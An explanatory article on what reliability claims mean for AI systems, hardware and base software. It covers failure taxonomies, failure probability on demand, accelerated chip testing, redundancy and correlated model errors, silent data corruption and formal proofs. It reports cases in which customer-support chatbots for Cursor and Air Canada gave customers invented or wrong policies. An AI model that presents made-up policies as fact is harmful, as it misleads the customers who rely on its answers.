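# Reliability claims for learned behaviour, hardware and base software

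## What a reliability claim says

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a thing to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time or number of uses and under stated conditions. International standards use nearly these words, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, applies the definition to AI systems. Engineers have long made such claims about hardware, where parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, not because it wears out, and such failures are harder to quantify. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a trained model's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that somebody wrote down. A chatbot depends on hardware, ordinary software and learned behaviour, so a claim that it is reliable, or "error-free",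 can mean several different things.

### One answer and the layers under it

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, were logged out whenever they switched machines. When they wrote to customer support, someone called "Sam" emailed back that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). "Sam" was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which excerpts a report in The Register, attributes the logouts to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. This one arose on slow connections and created unwanted sessions.

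Several layers had to work before that email could arrive. Chips carried out the arithmetic. An operating system shared the chips among programs, and a compiler had translated those programs from source code into instructions the chips could execute. Serving code passed the customer's message to the model and returned the model's text. Programmers wrote the operating system, compiler and serving code as explicit rules, and together these can be called "base software". The next layer up was the trained weights, the numbers that training had adjusted until the model produced plausible text. The email also depended on the mail system, any documents the bot could consult, and the people who had decided that a bot should answer first.

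Neither account mentions any trouble with the chips, the operating system or the mail. The email arrived and was readable, so "it works" was apparently true of those layers, but the answer in the email was false. Better chips would not have corrected it. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company behind Cursor, blamed the "front-line AI support bot", which leaves open whether the fault was in the weights or in the instructions and documents the company had given the bot.

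A customer usually can't tell which layer went wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an airline's chatbot had told a grieving passenger to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The web page linked in the same reply ruled out applications after travel. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the error could have come from a hand-written rule or a trained model. The source of the error did not affect the outcome. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of it against another.

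That second point affects what counts as part of the system. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treats people as components whenever a system meets its criteria only if they act in certain ways, and it calls for the evidence to include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way. For example, if a support bot is safe to use only when customers double-check its answers, those customers are part of the system.

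The word "reliable" also has two meanings. People who run servers tend to mean that the service responds, while customers mean that the answer is right. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes a halt failure, where the service stops, from a content failure, where it delivers the wrong information. Sam's email was a content failure from a service that had not halted, and in the paper's terms it was also unsignalled, because no warning came with it. The paper's definitions are stricter than common usage. Availability is readiness for *correct* service and reliability is continuity of *correct* service, so a server that promptly returns falsehoods has neither. Uptime figures seldom count content failures, because a monitoring program can detect silence far more easily than a false sentence.

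### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues place failure, error and fault, which are synonyms in everyday speech, in a causal chain. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of the error.

In Cursor's logouts, the race condition was the fault, and it lay dormant for people on fast connections. A slow connection activated it and produced an error, an unwanted session in the system's records. The error became a failure when it reached the user, who lost their login. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. A component's failure is in turn a fault for whatever relies on it. If a chip returns a wrong sum, the chip has failed, and the wrong sum is an external fault that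 the program running on it may or may not tolerate. Taken literally, "this system makes no errors" is therefore a stronger claim than anyone needs. People who say it almost always mean that the system has no failures of some particular kind.

Failures also differ in how they arise. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation (quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). A systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like (Electropedia, *systematic failure*, 2014, taken from the same standard). A rough test is whether replacing the part with a new one of the same design fixes the problem. This works for a worn-out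 memory chip but not for a race condition, because every copy of the program has it.

Failures of learned behaviour are systematic, because copying the weights to new chips copies the same tendencies. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, but this randomness is part of the design and new hardware will not remove it.

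Systematic failures can be given a probability even if they are deterministic. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard explanation from software engineering. A frozen program either fails on a given input in a given state or it does not, but the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failure, and nobody knows which inputs will come next. The probability reflects both uncertainties, plus any randomness in the system's own answers.

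### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Calling an answer a failure requires a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to judge the answer against. A specification makes two checks possible, verification and validation. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on how the standards use these terms, gives the example of company X, which sells a box that performs task M. X verifies the box by confirming that it performs M. Company Y, which needs M done inside its own system, validates the box by checking that it performs M under that system's conditions. A model's score on a public test resembles verification, and a bank's trial of the same model on its own customers' letters resembles validation.

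The chapter also points out that the standards have no word for software that meets its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification left out. If the specification for Cursor's bot had required a polite, on-topic reply within ten minutes, Sam's email would have met it. Avižienis and colleagues close part of this gap by defining failure relative to the system's purpose rather than its written description. By their definition, the email is a failure caused partly by a specification fault. They accept that people may recognise such failures only afterwards and may disagree about them.

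The procedure that decides in practice whether an answer is a failure is called an oracle. It may be a price list, a program that runs automated checks, a panel of reviewers, or another model. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the oracle's judgement of it, because an oracle can miss failures and can also judge good answers to be failures. The bereavement page would have been a fairly good oracle for the airline's chatbot. For the tone of an email, the best oracle may be a group of people who do not fully agree.

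### The same program, two failure probabilities

With an oracle in hand, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is a simple sum. Zhao gives it in this form, here with slightly lighter notation:

$$\text{PFD} = \sum_{x} O(x, f(x)) \, P_{op}(x)$$

Here *x* is one demand on the system, *f(x)* is the system's response, and *O* is the oracle's verdict: 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise. *P<sub>op</sub>(x)* is the operational profile, the probability that the next demand will be *x*. The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails. IEC 61508 uses the term only for dangerous failures of a safety function, but the formula works for any definition of failure. It assumes a fixed version of the system, the same starting state for each demand and an accurate oracle. If the system's responses are partly random, *O* becomes the fraction of its responses to *x* that count as failures.

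A hypothetical program that prices parcels has two bugs. One misprices every foreign parcel over 20 kg, and the other misprices every return label. Two shops use the program.

| Demand | Fails? | Shop A's share | Shop B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic parcel | 0 | 0.950 | 0.300 |
| Foreign parcel up to 20 kg | 0 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| Foreign parcel over 20 kg | 1 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| Return label | 1 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

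For Shop A the sum is 0.002, or one wrong price in 500. For Shop B it is 0.150 + 0.050 = 0.200, or one in five. The code is identical, but the failure probabilities differ by a factor of 100. If demands are independent, Shop A has about an 82% chance of pricing its next 100 parcels without a mistake (0.998 to the power 100), while Shop B has about an 11% chance of doing so for its next ten. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) likewise defines a language model's reliability over a run of demands, as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks under a given operational profile.

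A bug count doesn't measure reliability, because it ignores how often each bug causes a failure in use. Fixing the return-label bug doesn't make the software more reliable for Shop A, which never prints return labels. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

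Test scores for language models have the same weakness. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another in an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, a weighted average gives about 13% wrong answers. With the proportions reversed, it gives about 41%. Both mixes are illustrative, and the main difficulty in practice is finding out what people ask.

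The operational profile also helps to separate reliability from safety and security. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A program that often misprices parcels by a penny is unreliable but endangers nobody. A system with a low PFD may still be unsafe, because its rare failures may cause terrible harm. It may also be insecure, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail and sends them repeatedly, instead of drawing inputs from the operational profile.

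### From "no errors" to a claim someone can check

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The failure definition has to cover both wrong results and unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action or a privacy breach. The envelope specifies the intended users, the distribution of inputs, the tools the system relies on, and how far conditions may drift or become hostile. The evidence combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while the conditions in the envelope stay materially the same.

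The National Research Council had asked for much the same almost two decades earlier, but it also wanted the claim to state a level of dependability, preferably as a number. That addition seems worth keeping, because a claim with all three of the later paper's elements but no stated level can still be too vague to be proved wrong.

Pan and colleagues apply their scheme to self-driving cars on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define a failure as a disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode. A disengagement is not a crash, and counting disengagements misses dangerous driving where nobody took over. A claim about a failure rate also needs a record of use, such as miles driven. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Zoox's rate was higher, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083.

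Now take "this system makes no errors", said of a support bot like Cursor's. With invented numbers, a version that meets the requirements might read:

> Version 12 of the support service invents or misstates a company policy in fewer than 1 in 200 replies to English-language account and billing emails from paying customers, given the mix of emails that arrived from March to May. Staff checked a random sample of 2,000 replies from that period against the written policies and found 4 such failures, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.46%. The claim lapses if the company changes the model, its instructions, the policy documents or the serving code, or if the mix of emails shifts.

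The confidence bound allows for luck in the sample, so it matters that the bound, and not just the observed 0.2%, is below the limit. In Zhao's own hypothetical case, a bot for billing disputes has an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, below the limit of 2.5%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance.

The rewritten claim is still open to challenge. The staff may have missed some false policies. Many of the 2,000 emails may concern the same few incidents, in which case they provide much less information than 2,000 independent ones. The clause about the mix of emails is probably the weakest, as the Cursor case shows. The race condition in the login code changed what customers asked the bot, because few can have had reason to ask about unexplained logouts before it began. A test on the previous month's emails might therefore have hardly covered the question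 the bot got wrong.

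## Hardware failure rates and redundancy

Engineers can estimate a chip's reliability by running a batch of identical chips, counting the failures and applying the result to the next batch. Physical wear also tends to make chips fail independently, so a spare can take over when one fails. Programs and trained models lack both advantages, and chips have them to a lesser degree than the textbook methods assume.

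### Estimating a failure rate

A good chip fails so seldom that a manufacturer cannot wait for failures at ordinary temperatures. In an accelerated life test, engineers run a batch hot and convert the test hours into hours of normal use. For many kinds of wear, the conversion factor comes from the Arrhenius equation:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{use}} - \frac{1}{T_{test}}\right)\right]$$

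Here *E<sub>a</sub>* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the wear, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, an hour at 125 °C is equivalent to about 78 hours at 55 °C. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and two of them fail. That is equivalent to about 78 million chip-hours at 55 °C, so the estimated failure rate at that temperature is about 26 per billion hours. Engineers write this as 26 FIT, short for "failures in time". The instrument maker PR electronics lists the unit in its safety glossary.

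The estimate is accurate only if the activation energy is. At 0.5 electronvolts, each test hour is equivalent to about 22 hours of ordinary use, and the same two failures imply 89 FIT.

Manufacturers can check failure rates against field returns by dividing the number of failed chips that customers send back by the total hours that all the shipped chips have run. The rate looks too low when failed chips aren't returned, and the returns themselves can be hard to interpret. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google sends back fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds for detailed analysis. Vendors found no fault in 36% of the chips it sent back, and another 7% were damaged in transit.

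A single rate also doesn't show how failures change with age. The failure rate of a population of chips typically follows a "bathtub curve". It starts high as chips with manufacturing defects fail, stays low and roughly flat for years, and rises again as chips wear out. Manufacturers try to trigger the early failures before shipping by stressing chips with heat and high voltage, which is called burn-in. This misses some of them, and Mitra and colleagues classify 29% of the chips that Google sent for analysis as early-life failures.

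For the flat part of the curve, engineers usually assume a constant failure rate *λ*. The probability that a part survives to time *t* is then

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/*λ*. At 26 FIT the MTBF is about 38 million hours, or 4,400 years. No chip will last that long, because the flat part of the curve ends long before. The figure means that among 4,400 such chips in mid-life, about one fails each year. Even if the rate stayed constant forever, only 37% of the chips would reach the MTBF, since *e*<sup>−1</sup> is about 0.37.

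Pan and colleagues extend accelerated testing to AI systems. Testers can run more tasks than users would, feed the system corrupted or hostile inputs, or break the tools it relies on. Such tests find weaknesses sooner, but they are better at showing how a system fails than how often, because no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation converts a failure rate under hostile inputs into a rate for ordinary use.

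### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when the pressure is too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the function's probability of dangerous failure on demand if it has to act less than once a year, and on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the bands, shown here with the hourly rates also converted to billions of hours.

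| SIL | Dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

A failure rate of 26 per billion hours is inside the SIL 3 band, but a chip with that rate does not by itself make a system SIL 3, because the sensor and the valve can fail too, and their rates add to the chip's. According to the equipment maker ABB, a function must also meet limits on its architecture, such as how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and must have "systematic capability", which depends on how engineers designed and implemented it.

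The extra requirement exists because the hourly limit does not cover design mistakes. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to the related standard for machinery, applies the limit to dangerous *random* hardware failures. The standards address systematic failures, such as design mistakes, mainly by requiring stricter development methods at higher levels. A SIL 3 certificate for a controller that contains software therefore does not mean that anyone measured the software failing fewer than 100 times in a billion hours.

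### Voting and common causes

Engineers can also build a system that survives the failure of a part. In triple modular redundancy, three units do the same job and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them agree on. Let *R* be the probability that one unit works throughout the mission, and assume that the units fail independently and the voter never fails. All three units work with probability *R*³. There are three ways for exactly two to work, each with probability *R*²(1 − *R*). The system's reliability is the total:

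$$R_{2/3} = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

For *R* = 0.99, this comes to 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, a 34-fold improvement, even though the individual parts are no more reliable.

If *R* is below 0.5, voting makes the trio less reliable than one unit, because two bad units usually outvote a good one. With a constant failure rate and no repairs, *R* eventually falls that low for any part. The average life of the trio is 5/(6*λ*), shorter than the 1/*λ* of a single unit. Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions, or systems where somebody replaces failed units promptly.

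The independence assumption matters much more. An aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, a case that the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), cite as a warning. Reliability engineers allow for such events with a common-cause fraction. Suppose each unit fails with probability *q* = 0.01, and a fraction *γ* of that probability comes from causes that disable all three units together. The trio then fails with probability

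$$\gamma q + (1-\gamma q)(3p^2 - 2p^3), \quad p = (1-\gamma)q$$

| Common-cause fraction | Trio's failure probability | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00030 | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.00039 | 26 times |
| 5% | 0.00077 | 13 times |
| 10% | 0.00124 | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.00507 | 2 times |

A common-cause fraction *γ* of 5% removes more than half of the improvement from redundancy. However good the parts are, the improvement cannot exceed 1/*γ*, so a 10% fraction limits it to a factor of ten. Better parts make the independence assumption more misleading. If each unit fails once in 10,000 missions and 10% of those failures have a shared cause, the formula that assumes independence understates the trio's failure probability by a factor of more than 300.

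The voter can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to language-model agents and notes that adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure probability below the voter's. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer means the voter no longer decides those cases, but the reviewer is another component that can fail.

### Independently written programs

Three copies of one program share every bug, so for design faults their common-cause fraction is 100%. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by using separate teams to write the program from the same specification, then taking a vote among the programs' outputs. It relies on the assumption that separate teams make separate mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of redundancy against physical wear does not automatically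 extend to design faults.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

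Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. With independent failures at the observed rates, the chance of eight versions failing on the same input even once in the million tests would have been less than one in ten billion.

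Versions can fail together even when their programmers don't copy from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two given versions would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. A two-out-of-three vote also fails on half the hard inputs, so it fails on 0.5% of all inputs, the same as a single version.

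Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since reproduced the result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running software. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

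Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio and found that the mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They consider this strong evidence for the method, but the benefit was uneven. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting easily overrules a lone bad program but does little against a shared mistake. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, so the trios that failed tended to repeat nearly the whole of one common bug.

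Measured correlations cannot support the strongest claims for redundancy. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming failures are independent at the extreme reliabilities that life-critical systems need.

### Models that make the same mistakes

People often use a second AI model to check the first, or ask several models and take the majority answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often different models make the same errors. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across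 companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, a range taken from earlier research on different questions.

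Shared errors can make a large panel less accurate than its best member, because a majority vote selects a wrong answer if most members choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

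Even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers fails on questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about 2.5 times the share predicted by a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

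Pairwise correlations can fail to reflect this limit. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and any two of them share exactly one error. The pairwise correlations are the same whether the shared errors fall on three different questions, so that some model is always right, or on a single question, so that all three models get it wrong.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) directly measured how often two agents built on one model fail together. Pairs of agents carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had followed the rules. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When the second agent failed,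 the first had also failed in about 98% of cases.

In this experiment the second agent received the first one's work, so it may have inherited some failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that never saw each other's output, including a two-out-of-three arrangement, and again found that failures were strongly dependent. Replacing the second agent's model with a different one reduced the association in every arrangement, but substantial dependence remained. With a model from another company, the two agents still failed together on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Whether the different model came from the same company or another one made no consistent difference.

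The same dependence makes multiplication underestimate the reliability of a chain of similar agents and overestimate that of a backup. If a job needs both agents to succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 38%, but in the same-model experiment both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless evidence supports independence.

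### Silent data corruption

The voting arithmetic suits hardware better than software, but some chips still produce wrong results without crashing or signalling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and programmers usually assume it does not happen.

Mitra and colleagues found that known defective processors at Google produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks of continuous running. For defective machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the median was 916,000. Both rates apply only to chips already known to be defective, not to Google's whole fleet.

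Across the fleet, about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, with figures for individual platforms ranging from 318 to 1,857. These are among the about 5,000 defective chips per million that pass the manufacturer's tests and fail later. The industry expects no more than 100 to 500 such defective chips per million. Mitra and colleagues regard their counts of silently corrupting chips as lower bounds because their tests are incomplete.

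Multiplying the prevalence of defective processors in the fleet by their median error rate gives an average of roughly 820 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours. This average is misleading because a population failure rate is suited to similar parts, and these chips are not alike. About 999 in 1,000 have no known tendency to corrupt data, and the remaining one does so repeatedly.

A defect rate of one chip in a thousand is a practical problem at the scale of AI training. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators would contain about 16 defective ones and, at Google's median rate, would produce a wrong output about every three days. The rates reported from real training runs are similar in magnitude. Meta recorded six incidents of corruption in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips, and Google reported a disruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models. These figures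 include only the corruption that someone noticed.

Finding a faulty chip is slow. On one Google platform, testing just before machines entered service caught 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found only afterwards. Engineers may spend months working out whether the hardware or the software is at fault. Similarly, a compiler fault can be mistaken for a badly trained model. Running every calculation on several different chips and comparing the results would catch most such errors, since different chips rarely share the same defect, but it would at least double the computing cost.

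To study how hardware faults affect training, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during the matrix multiplications that take up much of a training run. Faults did little harm in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, but far more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. In a model with 60 million parameters, faults about once every 100 steps raised the final loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.50 to 3.61. This undid the progress from 3,000 to 4,000 of the run's 10,000 steps. Detecting suspicious updates and recomputing those steps brought the loss back to 3.50 and slowed training by about 1%.

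Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that these fault rates were far above real ones. In a shorter experiment with faults about once every 1,000 steps, the loss was the same as without faults. Occasional corruption therefore need not ruin a model, although a stable loss does not prove that the training was clean. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that faults in the "query" and "key" calculations, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely disturbed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of training among faults in the forward pass. Recalculating those values and monitoring the rest of the computation kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

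In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the results that software most often looks for, so simple checks for absurd values would miss nearly all of them. About half had become zero, and nearly all of the others were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Most of those had more than one flipped bit, so the single-bit faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected are a simplified version of what a defective chip does.

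## What testing and proof establish about base software

Engineers give programs failure probabilities even though programs don't wear out, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a design fault will next arrive. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, was allowed to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

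Littlewood considers the usual contrast between "random" and "systematic" failures very misleading, because it suggests that software needs no probabilities. Some software faults look random to the engineers who investigate them, because the faults depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

### A bug count is not a failure rate

Some faults are triggered far more often than others. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao cites. Adams sorted the faults in each product into eight classes by the average time one fault takes to cause a failure. Littlewood reprints the results, and the first product's figures appear below with the times converted to years. The last column is each class's share of the faults multiplied by its failure rate.

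| Average time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fixing every fault in the first two rows would remove 63% of all faults and 2.4% of the failures. Fixing those in the last two rows would remove 1.9% of all faults and about two thirds of the failures. The other eight products have a similar spread, with 31% to 34% of their faults in the 5,000-year class.

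The spread also explains why debugging gets slower. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood reports that in one command-and-control system the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Reaching 130 failures took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching 40, for a 3.6-fold improvement.

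Testers cannot assume that a program will work on inputs between those they have tested, as engineers can with physical objects. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles an order for ten items may fail on an order for nine. Jackson points out in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that a successful test gives no information about a distinct but similar input. Testing every input is feasible only for the smallest components. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion tests a second. Automatic test generation helps, but one of the better techniques that Jackson cites reached only 36% of the branches in a component it tested.

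### Old faults in widely used software

A fault that makes a machine fail about once every 5,000 years causes about 200 failures a year across a million machines. Developers of heavily used base software would therefore be expected to have found and fixed most of the faults that ordinary use triggers. The remaining faults need unusual inputs, which attackers look for.

In October 2026, security officials warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. The flaws had existed for decades and let an attacker take over a server without a password, though demonstrating such an attack took an exceptionally complex chain of steps. Wikipedia took some services offline until its engineers could install the fix.

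AI systems found many other flaws in 2026 besides the two in PHP. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to 680 open-source projects, including Linux, the FreeBSD operating system, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that check. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported vulnerabilities. Two days later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

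These are fault counts, and like Adams's they are little guide to how often the software fails in ordinary use. But if an attacker can find a fault's trigger for about a thousand dollars, the trigger's rarity in normal traffic gives little protection. The counts also give little reassurance about the remaining faults because, as Jackson notes, finding bugs is evidence that there are more to find.

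### How a proof about a program works

Testing checks a program on one input at a time, while formal verification can cover every input by proving mathematically that the program meets its specification.

The engineers begin with a *model*, a mathematical description of what each operation in the programming language does. They write the *specification* in the same mathematical language. The theorem to prove is that, according to the model, the program can do only what the specification permits. People or automatic tools write the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof does not establish the model's assumptions, such as that the processor works correctly. Somebody has to trust these assumptions or check them in another way.

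Binary search shows where this can go wrong. To find a name in a sorted list, a program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. It calculates the middle position as the average of the lowest and highest positions still in play, rounded down. A sensible specification is that the middle must lie between the two ends, and the proof is short:

$$low \le high \;\Rightarrow\; 2\,low \le low + high \le 2\,high \;\Rightarrow\; low \le \left\lfloor\frac{low + high}{2}\right\rfloor \le high$$

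The formula (*low* + *high*) / 2 gives the correct middle position for whole numbers of any size, but in Java an ordinary integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 2 billion, the program calculates a middle position of about minus 397 million and crashes. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this bug for about nine years. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had proved a program with the same bug correct.

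The proof's logic was sound, but its model of arithmetic did not match the machine's. A proof checker would also have accepted it unless someone had specified 32-bit integers. The specification is also weaker than it looks, because a function that always returned *low* would satisfy it but make the search examine the list one entry at a time.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified operating-system software is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the seL4 kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The first proof of the kernel covered 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4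 News*, the team finished it on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

The central theorem is that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. In the original paper, Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling and hardware were all correct. The team has since removed some of these assumptions. Separate tools now check that the compiled program matches the C code, so on supported processors nobody has to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the specification enforces certain security properties, such as keeping one program's data secret from another. Heiser explains that they did this because a kernel can match a bad specification. No proof can fully establish that a specification is good, because what people expect of a kernel is partly informal.

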